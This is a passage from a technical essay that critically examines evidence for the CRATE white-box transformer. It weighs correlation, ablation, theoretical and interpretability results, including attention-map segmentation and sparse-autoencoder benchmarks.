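| Average of the four | 0.362 | 0.276 | 0.213 | 0.313 | 0.167 | 0.409 |
| Overall | 0.445 | 0.415 | 0.333 | 0.407 | 0.173 | 0.337 |

The SRR measure has the highest overall coefficient at both widths, but at width 384 its lead over inverse margin is too small to rank the two. The printed coefficients at that width are consistent with 31 networks rather than the expected 32, so one run probably dropped out. Of the 465 pairs that 31 networks give, the SRR measure orders 336 correctly and inverse margin orders 329. At width 768, flatness is ahead of the SRR measure on the average of the four factors.

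Still, the correlation is probably not due to chance. If the SRR measure were unrelated to the gap and the 31 networks were independent, $\tau$ would typically fall within 0.13 of zero. The networks share settings, so they are not fully independent, but the observed $\tau$ of 0.445 is far outside that range.

The most impressive score, 0.714 for model type, rests on less evidence than it seems to, because it comes from comparing the same four variants under several settings. If the variants rank in much the same order each time, this is close to a single comparison of four designs. A random ranking of four items has a one in six chance of getting at least five of the six pairs right. The parameter count scored −0.572 on the same factor, so assuming that more parameters are better would have beaten every baseline in the study, although only CRATE differs from the other three in size.

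### What the correlation leaves open

A third factor can move both quantities, so a coefficient closer to one doesn't mean a stronger causal relationship, although Hu and colleagues write that it does. For example, raising the learning rate fivefold might lengthen the tokens, which changes the coding rates, and separately change how much the network overfits. Networks that differ only in learning rate would then show a strong correlation even if neither quantity affected the other.

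The generalisation gap also differs from accuracy. All the networks stopped at nearly the same training loss, so the gap is essentially the validation loss, which depends heavily on confidence. A wrong prediction that gives the true class a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 nats to the loss, and one that gives it 0.001 adds 6.9, but both count as one error.

A network can have a small gap between training and validation performance and still be inaccurate. An untrained network has a gap close to zero because it does equally badly on training and validation images, and its accuracy on ten classes is about 10%. It also has the lowest (best) SRR measure, since the measure rises during training. Within a single run, the SRR measure and the gap can therefore rise together while accuracy improves.

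It is also unclear which term produces the correlation. In the scatter plot for width 768, the SRR measure ranges from about 0.29 to 0.35. The printed formula could hardly give such small values, because the undivided count alone would add thousands of nats, so the calculation must have rescaled at least part of the sum. Dividing the whole sum by one number would leave the ranking unchanged, but dividing only the count could change it.

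Hu and colleagues found the correlation clearer among models of the same width than across widths. They sensibly limit their conclusion to the CRATE family. The study shows that the SRR measure has some predictive value among closely related models trained on one small dataset.

### Adding the objective to the training loss

An intervention is better evidence of cause than a correlation. Hu and colleagues added the SRR measure, multiplied by 0.001, to the cross-entropy loss. To save computation, they applied it to one layer at a time, either a fixed layer or one repeatedly chosen at random during training. They also blocked its gradient from reaching earlier layers, so the SRR term changed only the weights of the layer it was applied to.

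Their main results use the last layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Variant | CIFAR-10, ordinary loss | Last layer penalised | Random layer penalised | CIFAR-100, ordinary loss | Last layer penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | 76.87 | 77.61 | 75.19 | 43.40 | 44.53 |
| CRATE-N | 81.52 | 81.91 | 79.66 | 55.11 | 55.62 |
| CRATE-T | 85.49 | 85.52 | 84.27 | 60.59 | 60.69 |
| CRATE | 86.67 | 86.79 | 85.36 | 62.40 | 62.52 |

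Penalising the last layer raised accuracy in all eight comparisons, which Hu and colleagues call a consistent improvement. But for CRATE itself the gain is 0.12 points on each dataset, or 12 more images classified correctly out of the 10,000 in each CIFAR test set. They report no error bars, citing lack of time, and don't mention repeating the runs with different seeds.

The gains for CRATE and CRATE-T are indistinguishable from noise. If exactly one of two networks is right on 10% of the test images, the choice of images alone gives the difference in their accuracy a standard error of about 0.3 points. Variation between training runs adds to this error. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds, detecting a true gain of 0.12 points with 80% probability would take about 100 runs with the penalty and 100 without. Detecting a gain of 0.74 points, as for CRATE-C on CIFAR-10,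 would take only about three of each, so that result is more likely to replicate.

The results for other layers are another hint of noise. Penalising layers 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 of CRATE-N gave accuracies between 80.83% and 82.41%, with no steady trend by depth, and three of the six were below the unpenalised network. Hu and colleagues also tried five penalty strengths and kept the best, without saying which images they used to choose. If they used the test images, this selection alone could produce gains of this size.

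The random-layer results are harder to dismiss because this version applies the objective throughout the network, which is closest to what the theory recommends. It lowered accuracy in all four variants, by 1.2 to 1.9 points. Switching the penalised layer during training may have caused the drop by making optimisation unstable. Penalising every layer at every step would help to test this, but would require more computation.

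Even a reliable gain in accuracy would not show that a better objective value caused it. Hu and colleagues do not report whether the penalty lowered the SRR measure. As written, the penalty cannot train the sparsity term, because the count of nonzero entries has zero gradient almost everywhere. The penalty can lower $R^c$ just by shortening the basis vectors in $U$, which would make it a form of weight decay. In the last layer, the classifier uses only one of the tokens that the penalty covers.

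Before crediting the objective, I would want to see results for two controls, ordinary weight decay on $U$ and the same penalty with its sign reversed. If either improved accuracy as much, the gain would have little to do with sparse rate reduction.

### Accuracy of the more faithful variants

CRATE-N, which subtracts the attention output to lower $R^c$, beats CRATE-C by 4.65 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.71 on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues conclude that it performs better "by following the SRR principle more faithfully".

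Their own appendix weakens this conclusion. It includes two further networks that, like CRATE-T, differ from CRATE-C only in the matrix that maps the head outputs back to the tokens:

| Network | Output matrix | Trainable parameters | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | $U$ | 3.94 million | 76.87% |
| CRATE-Fix | Fixed random matrix | 3.94 million | 80.73% |
| CRATE-N | $U$, subtracted | 3.94 million | 81.52% |
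| CRATE-Identity | Identity matrix | 3.94 million | 83.18% |
| CRATE-T | $U^{\top}$ | 3.94 million | 85.49% |
| CRATE | Learned matrix $W$ | 5.71 million | 86.67% |

A fixed random matrix, which has no connection to the objective, achieves 83% of CRATE-N's improvement over CRATE-C. The identity matrix does better than CRATE-N, and the transpose does better still. Almost any change to CRATE-C's output seems to help, so CRATE-N's success is weak evidence that lowering $R^c$ matters.

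CRATE-C may have poor accuracy because it repeatedly adds averages of similar tokens, which can make all tokens alike. Subtracting those averages would keep the tokens distinct. The new output matrix in the other networks may improve accuracy for a different reason, by letting each head write into other heads' subspaces. Nobody has tested these explanations, but neither depends on sparse rate reduction.

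Whether CRATE-N is more faithful also depends on whether token length is held fixed. A better test would measure how far each trained network's attention block lowers $R^c$, with and without rescaling, and plot accuracy against that reduction. It should include a network that takes the exact gradient step, which is the most faithful design available and is missing from the table.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that CRATE-N trails CRATE-T and say this calls for a closer look at what each component does. They also say their experiments are too small to settle whether sparse rate reduction is a sound design principle. In these experiments, the least faithful networks are the most accurate, although CRATE's extra parameters may explain part of its lead.

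### What the best representations look like

Theory could support the objective by showing that its optimal representations make classification easy. Most of the available theory concerns the class-labelled version from 2020, and there are no comparable results for CRATE's token version.

*A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds* studies the class-labelled objective with a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|Z\|_F^2$ on the size of the features, where $\lambda$ is positive but not too large. It starts from an earlier description of the local maximisers, the points that no small change can improve. At these points, different classes occupy perpendicular subspaces, and each class's features have equal energy in every direction they span. Every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle, which gradient ascent from a random start almost surely avoids.

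The new theorem covers points near the local maximisers. There, the distance to the nearest maximiser is at most a constant times the length of the gradient, so a small gradient means a maximiser is close. Gradient ascent with a small enough step therefore removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between the objective and its local maximum at each step. If that fraction were 10%, at most about 28% of the gap would remain after 12 steps.

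This is reassuring for optimisation, but reaching a local maximiser does not guarantee that the features can separate the classes. At a local maximiser, a class can use no directions at all. Even the all-zero representation is a local maximiser, because the two coding rates cancel for very small features and the size penalty then favours zero.

The theorem also assumes that ascent can change the features directly. Training a network changes only its weights, and the paper notes that the result then needs extra assumptions. One sufficient condition requires at least as many parameters as entries in the feature matrix. With 384 features for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the matrix has 19.2 million entries, while the CRATE network in the table above has 5.71 million parameters. Convergence may still occur without this condition. The paper leaves the sparse token version to future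 work.

An experiment in the same paper shows that the objective and accuracy can diverge. It trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with three optimisers. Linear classifiers then predicted the digits from the features. After 1,000 iterations, the results were:

| Optimiser | Objective | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGrad | 12.95 | 96.70% |
| RMSProp | 13.10 | 96.65% |
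| AdamW | 13.26 | 98.65% |

A higher objective did not reliably mean higher accuracy. The paper emphasises that AdamW had the best objective and the best accuracy, but RMSProp had a higher objective and lower accuracy than AdaGrad at all five reported checkpoints after the start. At iteration 600, RMSProp's objective also exceeded AdamW's, while its accuracy was 2.2 points lower. These are single runs, so they do not show which optimiser is better.

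*Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) considers the total coding rate $R$ alone. For centred features with fixed total energy, $R$ is highest when the energy is equal in all directions. Maximising $R$ therefore rules out collapse onto a few directions, but it does not determine which properties of the image the directions encode.

### Good geometry and wrong predictions

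*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* shows how much this can matter when the test data differ from the training data. It again studies the class-labelled objective, here with every feature vector fixed at length 1.

Its main example has two equally common classes and two binary inputs. The stable input always equals the label. The environmental input, such as the background of a photograph, differs from the label with probability $\delta$. One encoder uses only the stable input and another uses only the environmental input. Each maps its input to one of two perpendicular vectors.

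With $a = 2/\epsilon^2$, the highest possible objective is

$$J_{\star} = \log\!\left(1+\tfrac{a}{2}\right) - \tfrac12\log(1+a),$$

and the environmental encoder falls short of it by

$$\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{a^2}{1+a}\,\delta(1-\delta)\right).$$

With $a=2$ and $\delta=0.01$, the stable encoder scores 0.144 and the environmental one 0.137, about 95% of the optimum. A classifier trained on the environmental encoder has a 1% error rate. If the background association then reverses, so that $\delta=0.99$, the objective is still 0.137 because it depends on $\delta$ only through $\delta(1-\delta)$. But the same classifier's error rate rises to 99%, because the two classes have swapped positions while staying as well separated as before.

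The theorem generalises this example. An encoder can come arbitrarily close to the best objective value on the training data while its test error comes arbitrarily close to 100%, even if every test input can also occur in training. Adding the paper's requirement that one linear transformation of the features be optimal in every training environment does not prevent this failure, because perpendicular directions remain optimal however the labels are assigned to them.

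Exact optima in this model fail only when $\delta$ is zero in training, in which case the test data contain combinations that training never produced. When $\delta$ is above zero in training, the stable encoder scores strictly higher, and every exact optimum leads to correct predictions. The shift also has to be extreme. Cross-entropy would have much the same difficulty with a background that predicts 99% of the labels. The theorem shows that rate reduction offers no special protection, but it does not show that rate reduction is worse than other objectives.

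The paper adds a test on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training birds appear on a matching land or water background. A network trained with rate reduction classified 46.8% of the mismatched test images correctly, but only 10.9% of the waterbirds on land. The reported setup uses one seed and has no cross-entropy baseline, so the objective's effect on accuracy is unclear.

None of these theorems covers CRATE, and its token objective guarantees even less. The objective averages scores, each computed from a single image's tokens. A network that ignored its input and returned the same ideal token matrix for every photograph would therefore achieve the highest possible score, but its accuracy would be no better than guessing. The term $R(Z)$ prevents the tokens of one image from collapsing together, but it does not keep the representations of different images apart. The class-labelled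 objective does penalise this failure, because it pools features from many images and identical features have a rate reduction of zero.

In a real CRATE, the task loss has to keep the images distinguishable. Anyone who compares objective values with accuracy should therefore also report how much the pooled coding rate exceeds the average rate per image, a difference that is zero for the network that ignores its input.

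## Judging what the measurements say about interpretability

People who call CRATE interpretable can mean at least three things:

- In the design sense, every operation in the network has a mathematical derivation.
- In the behaviour sense, the trained layers carry out the steps of that derivation.
- In the meaning sense, a person can say what a given unit, direction or subspace stands for.

Yu and colleagues explicitly claim that their network is interpretable in the design sense. The claim is mostly fair, although the free matrix $W$ and the other departures from the derivation weaken it. Their layer-by-layer curves are evidence that the network is interpretable in the behaviour sense. In the long version of the paper, they add attention maps and a search for heads with a clear meaning, which are a different kind of evidence.

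Coding rates and sparsity are relevant only to the behaviour sense of interpretability. Engineers also know every operation in an ordinary transformer, because the code specifies it. CRATE's derivation adds a reason for each operation and a quantity that the operation should lower. Testers can measure that quantity, but the derivation doesn't establish what any unit represents.

### Why a compact, sparse code can have meaningless units

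Suppose a network represents four words with two units, and we compare two possible codes:

| Word | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Monday | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In code A, the first unit is active for animals and the second for days of the week. In code B, the first unit is active for "dog" and "Monday", and it has no sensible name. Yet with $\alpha = 1$, both codes have an $R$ of 1.10 nats and a nonzero share of 50%. If each axis is a subspace, both also have an $R^c$ of 0.69.

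A better sparsity index would not distinguish the two codes, because they contain the same four vectors in a different order. The coding rates, the nonzero share, the Hoyer and Gini indices and the effective rank do not depend on the order. Telling the codes apart requires knowing which word produced which vector, and none of these measures uses the content of the input.

Because $R$ is unchanged by rotation, only the sparsity term could favour single units over mixtures of them, but it can also favour using one unit for several concepts. "Dog" and "Monday" rarely describe the same token, so one unit can represent both without adding nonzero entries. Sharing units this way helps a network with 384 coordinates represent thousands of concepts.

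The sparsity term can also split a concept awkwardly. Suppose one unit represents "red" and another "round". A red ball activates both, which produces two nonzero entries, but a dedicated unit for "red and round" would produce only one. The sparser code therefore has a "red" unit that is inactive for red balls. Researchers who study sparse codes call this failure "feature absorption".

CRATE's defenders can reply that a trained network doesn't assign vectors to inputs at random. Similar inputs tend to get similar tokens, and the task loss rewards groupings that help predict a label or the next word. Bai and Ma (2024) argue more specifically, in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, that the attention block moves tokens towards axes with semantic meanings and the ISTA block then moves the axes apart, so each unit has a narrower meaning.

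This is plausible, but it assumes that the axes have meanings. Checking this assumption requires evidence about what the inputs contain, and CRATE's designers have published two kinds.

### Segmentation in the attention maps

Seven of the eight people who wrote the first CRATE paper looked for objects in the network's attention maps. In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023) trained CRATE and ordinary ViTs to classify the 14.2 million photographs of ImageNet-21k. They used the same optimiser and number of epochs for both, and gave neither any outlines of objects.

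For each attention head, they recorded how strongly the classification token attends to each image patch. They kept the top 60% of patches as a mask and compared it with hand-drawn outlines on 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. The score is the area that the mask and the object share, divided by the total area they cover together. For each type of object, they took the head with the highest score.

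They also ran MaskCut, a method that groups patches with similar features into objects, on 5,000 photographs from the COCO dataset. They scored the results by average precision, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when the boxes closely match real objects.

| Network | Training | Mask overlap (%) | Detection precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Small | Labels | 23.9 | 1.1 |
| CRATE-Base | Labels | 23.6 | 1.3 |
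| ViT-Small | Labels | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| ViT-Base | Labels | 19.2 | 0.4 |
| ViT-Small | DINO | 27.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-Base | DINO | 27.3 | 2.5 |

CRATE scores higher than the label-trained ViTs at both sizes and on both measures. The ViTs trained with DINO score higher still, so CRATE's architecture is not the only way to get such maps. CRATE's lead over the label-trained ViTs in mask overlap also falls from 9.8 points for the Small models to 4.4 for the Base models, because the ViT improves with size and CRATE does not.

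The overlap scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. If an object covers a quarter of the image, a mask made of 60% of the patches chosen at random would score 21%, and the best possible mask of that size would score 42%. These figures would change if the code instead keeps the patches that receive 60% of the attention. A plain blob in the middle would probably score higher than the random mask, since photographers tend to centre their subjects. Using the correct outlines to choose the best head also raises every score, and raises it more for a network with more heads.

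None of this explains away the difference between CRATE and the ViTs, provided that they have equal numbers of heads. Yu and colleagues also scored the four combinations of CRATE and ViT blocks, using the Small models:

| Attention | Second block | Mask overlap (%) | Detection precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSSA | ISTA | 23.9 | 0.8 |
| MSSA | MLP | 22.0 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary | ISTA | 18.4 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | MLP | 14.1 | 0.0 |

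Putting MSSA into an ordinary ViT closes about 80% of the gap in mask overlap. This is good evidence that CRATE's attention block produces the clearer maps. The detection scores are weaker evidence, because CRATE-Small scores 0.8 here and 1.1 in the main comparison. This difference is unexplained and as large as many of the effects in question.

The swap doesn't show that compression is responsible. In MSSA, the query and key projections are the same, so the classification token attends most to patches whose projections point the same way as its own. Ordinary attention can learn to match quite dissimilar tokens. Attention maps based on similarity may well follow object outlines whether or not the block lowers $R^c$. Yu and colleagues mention that Geoffrey Hinton suggested equal query, key and value projections for vision in 2021. His argument concerned wholes and parts, not coding rates.

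Their best reply is that the derivation led them to the shared projection, so the projection's success counts in favour of the method even if the original reason for using it is wrong. That is a fair defence of sparse rate reduction as a source of ideas, but claiming interpretability in the behaviour sense requires more evidence, such as a comparison of $R^c$ and mask overlap in the same networks. The closest evidence in the paper is that detection improves at deeper layers of CRATE, as the design predicts, but it also improves slightly with depth in the ViT.

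The most direct evidence for interpretability in the meaning sense comes from four heads. The researchers ran a CRATE on an image such as a photograph of a horse, picked the heads that seemed meaningful, and then looked at the same heads on other images. One appears to follow animals' legs, and the others appear to follow bodies, faces and ears. The researchers were right to check new images, but they both chose the heads and judged the results by eye, and they don't report how many of the remaining heads follow nothing in particular. With photographs that have labelled body parts, they could score every head in both CRATE and the ViT.

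### Automatic explanations of single units

Bai and Ma tested single units in CRATE and GPT-2 language models, which they trained with 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 layers on up to 160 billion tokens of text. Unlike the image version, their CRATE uses a dictionary with four times as many columns as a token has coordinates, and its ISTA block multiplies the sparse code by the dictionary before passing it on. The tokens passed between layers therefore need not be sparse, even though the code inside the block is.

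A language model does the interpreting, in four steps:

1. Collect the five text excerpts that activate a unit most strongly.
2. Give them to a first language model, which writes a short description of what the unit responds to.
3. Give only the description and some other excerpts to a second language model, which guesses how active the unit is at each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, and average it over units.

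The three versions of the score differ in the excerpts used for step 3. "Top-and-random" uses five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones, and "random-only" uses five random ones. These two come from OpenAI. The version from Anthropic uses excerpts of only eight tokens, drawn from the whole range of activation, and also gives the first model more examples. The table shows average correlations multiplied by 100, with CRATE first and GPT-2 second:

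| Layers | Top-and-random | Random-only | Short excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.05 / 4.2 | 6.95 / 1.95 | 11.35 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.57 | 8.43 / 1.37 | 11.23 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 7.96 / 5.4 | 6.36 / 3.14 | 10.4 / 8.52 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.34 | 5.12 / 2.67 | 8.88 / 8.65 |

CRATE scores higher in every comparison except the three with one layer, where it scores lower. Bai and Ma emphasise a relative improvement of up to 103%, which comes from the random-only score at six layers, where the average correlation rises from 0.03 to 0.06. At 12 layers, the size closest to a practical model, two of the three improvements are under half a point. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about half a per cent of the variation in a unit's activity, so most units in both networks remain largely unexplained.

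One of their examples shows how a score can mislead. A unit in the first layer of the three-layer CRATE scores 0.44, far above average. According to its description, it responds to the regulation of messenger RNA and its role in carbohydrate metabolism, with a focus on cancer. But the short excerpts that activate it most all contain "expression" or "overexpression", so the unit may just respond to part of that word. Because the test excerpts come from similar papers, the description would predict the activations fairly well even if it were wrong. Testing the unit on a sentence about facial expressions would distinguish the two explanations.

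The choice of excerpts matters just as much. Suppose a unit is active on one token in a thousand, independently each time. It then has a 73% chance of being silent on all 320 tokens in five random 64-token excerpts, which leaves the correlation undefined. Bai and Ma leave out such cases when they plot the scores for the 12-layer GPT-2. Scoring on random excerpts alone therefore works badly for very selective units, which is a problem because a sparse code is supposed to produce selective units.

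This could favour CRATE, because its measured activations are denser than GPT-2's. Bai and Ma acknowledge this and reply that they measure the representation itself for CRATE, but only the hidden units of the MLP for GPT-2. That is a reasonable defence of the design, but the explanation scores come from these same activations, so the network with the better scores has the denser units. The result can hardly show that greater sparsity made the units easier to explain.

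Bai and Ma's sparsity curves show that, after 1.6 billion training tokens, the share of active units in CRATE fell steadily from layer to layer, as the design predicts. This trend faded with further training. They suggest that the network overfitted to predicting the next token, which would mean that the task loss worked against the design objective.

The choice of second language model also affects the result. Bai and Ma normally used a model with 7 billion parameters and repeated some tests with a 70-billion-parameter model. On top-and-random scoring, the larger model reduced CRATE's average lead from 3.4 points to about 0.2 at two layers and from 4.6 to 1.6 at three, but the lead stayed at about 2.7 at six layers. Their conclusion that the choice makes no essential difference holds at six layers but not at two.

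Two other doubts have more convincing answers. A half-trained CRATE had lower explanation scores than the finished one, which is evidence against the idea that CRATE's units are simpler only because it predicts text less well than GPT-2. CRATE's smaller size at the same depth also doesn't seem to explain its scores, because the 12-layer CRATE beats the six-layer GPT-2 on all three, and each has about 81 million parameters. The remaining control would be a GPT-2 stopped early, when its loss equals CRATE's.

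### What sparse autoencoders show about sparsity

Most evidence on whether sparsity makes units meaningful comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It learns to reconstruct each activation vector accurately as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. CRATE's ISTA block solves nearly the same problem, so results on whether sparse autoencoders recover meaningful units are relevant to CRATE.

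Bai and Ma compared CRATE with sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2. The autoencoders' units did better on the score that uses short excerpts, but CRATE's did better on the one that uses longer excerpts. Bai and Ma attribute the reversal to the fact that almost 99% of the autoencoders' activations are zero. If so, both scores partly measure how often a unit is active.

A more basic problem is that explanation scores can be high even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a separate language model describe 100 units sampled from each autoencoder, then use each description to judge whether a text had the right tokens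 marked as active.

For the largest Pythia, the scores of trained and random models overlapped. A control in which every token received a fresh random vector scored near chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure. To explain the overlap, Heap and colleagues suggest that language may already be sparse, with most concepts appearing rarely, and that random layers may preserve this sparsity or increase it. When the researchers passed word vectors through a small untrained network, a sparse autoencoder needed fewer active units to reconstruct the outputs than to reconstruct the inputs.

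They did find a difference that the scores did not capture. In the trained models, units in deeper layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, many units at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. "Active on the word 'the'" is an accurate and understandable description of a unit, but it gives no information about what the network learned.

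Heap and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders may still capture more from a trained model than from a random one. Earlier studies of one-layer language models and of models trained on chess games found clear differences. The result from Heap and colleagues matters for CRATE because Bai and Ma use the same kind of score but do not report it for an untrained CRATE. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of a score of 8 comes from training.

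Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on data built from known directions. They made artificial activations with 100 coordinates, each the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, some common and some rare. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder with the ideal settings for this data, 3,200 units with about 20 active at once. All four explained about 71% of the variance. One type recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

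So codes with equal sparsity and equal accuracy differed about fivefold in how many true directions they found. The toy example of dogs and Mondays shows the same problem on a smaller scale. A low share of nonzero entries and a small reconstruction error, the two numbers one would report for the ISTA block, do not establish that the units match anything real.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, with some parts fixed at or kept near their random starting values. In the mildest version, each dictionary direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This version's explanation score was 0.88, against 0.90 for full training, so the explanation test hardly distinguishes the two. But a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a lot of room in 2,304 dimensions, so calling these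 directions random is an overstatement.

*SAEBench* (2025), the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, also has problems. It combines explanation scores with tests of whether a few units suffice to detect a concept and tests that edit units and observe the effect. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether the benchmark's scores are repeatable, whether they improve as an autoencoder trains, and whether they agree with the truth on artificial data.

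Two of the editing tests did badly. One removes the units most closely tied to a concept and checks whether a detector for that concept is impaired more than detectors for related ones. When Chanin removed 50 units and repeated the test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 23% of their mean. With 500 units removed, the scores got worse as the autoencoder trained. The other test is meant to remove a misleading association, and its score also fell during training. With many units removed, that score was negatively correlated with the true quality of artificial autoencoders.

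The most dependable test used 113 datasets to check whether one or a few units can detect a concept, but even it ranked similar autoencoders poorly. Different tests produced almost unrelated rankings of four variants of one design, with an average rank correlation of 0.08. The usual evidence in a paper is a single test on a single pair of networks, which could easily identify the wrong network as more interpretable.

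CRATE has a real advantage over sparse autoencoders. Researchers add a sparse autoencoder to a trained network, so its units may be products of the fitting, and its reconstruction is never perfect. CRATE computes with its own sparse code, so its units affect the output whatever they mean, and an experimenter can change one without first replacing the tokens with an inexact copy. CRATE doesn't have this advantage over GPT-2, because an experimenter can edit GPT-2's MLP units just as exactly.

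### Interventions with predicted effects

Changing a unit and checking whether the output changes as predicted would give stronger evidence linking CRATE's structure to meaning than any correlation. Bai and Ma took a first step by switching on single units in CRATE and listing the words whose predicted probability rose most. The words fit the units' descriptions in the selected examples they show, but they report no success rate and no comparison with GPT-2.

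RAVEL, one of the tests in *SAEBench*, is a fuller version of this kind of test. For example, given the sentence "Paris is in France", the experimenter replaces the values of some units for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The experimenter chooses these units so that the model should now place Paris in Japan but still state that people in Paris speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

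The baseline for the overall RAVEL score is about 0.5, because an edit that does nothing would get about 0 for changing the intended fact and about 1 for preserving the others. Korznikov and colleagues report 0.57 to 0.62 for autoencoders with a completely random, frozen dictionary, and 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained ones. Measured from 0.5, the random dictionaries achieve only about a third to a half of the trained effect, though the paper calls their result surprisingly good. The version whose directions could turn by up to 37 degrees matched or beat full training. Chanin found the overall score highly repeatable, so this match is probably not just noise from the test.

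For CRATE, a convincing test would combine these lessons:

1. Pick units or subspaces at random, or test all of them, and describe each from one set of inputs.
2. Use the description to predict activity on new inputs, including some chosen to break it. For the unit supposedly about messenger RNA, these would include "facial expression" and a cancer paper that never uses the word.
3. Write down which outputs an edit should change and which it should leave alone. Only then make the edit.
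4. Repeat the edit on a random unit that is active equally often, or on a random subspace that holds the same share of the tokens' energy.
5. Run the whole procedure on an untrained CRATE and on a standard transformer with the same training data and, as far as possible, the same loss, using several seeds for each trained network.

Removing a token's component in subspace $k$, by replacing $z$ with $z - U_kU_k^{\top}z$ where $U_k$ is orthonormal, also changes the other subspaces, because the next LayerNorm rescales what remains. If subspace $k$ holds 19% of the token's energy, the remaining components grow by about 11%. Swapping in the component from another input, as RAVEL does, mostly avoids this. When learned subspaces overlap, removing one also removes part of the others.

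The choice of layer to edit also matters. In an image classifier, patch tokens have no effect on the prediction after the last attention block, so editing them there would always appear harmless. To test the head that seems to respond to legs, the experimenter could edit its subspace in an earlier layer and check whether a detector trained on later tokens stops detecting legs while a detector for faces still works.

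Such a test could also show whether the units' interpretability is related to the objective. It could be run on the four networks from the block-swapping experiment. If edits are equally precise in the two networks with MSSA, but $R^c$ falls with depth in only one of them, the shared projection is a more likely cause of the interpretable units than compression. If edits become more precise wherever $R^c$ falls at fixed energy, across layers and seeds, that would support the link between compression and interpretability on which the argument for CRATE depends.

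Few people ask this much of an ordinary transformer, which is a fair objection, but stronger claims are made for CRATE, and its design makes testing easier. A 12-layer CRATE with six heads has exactly 72 subspaces to test, while an ordinary network doesn't come with such a list. Testing all 72 is feasible, and a table that included the subspaces with no clear meaning would be far more informative than pictures of the best four.
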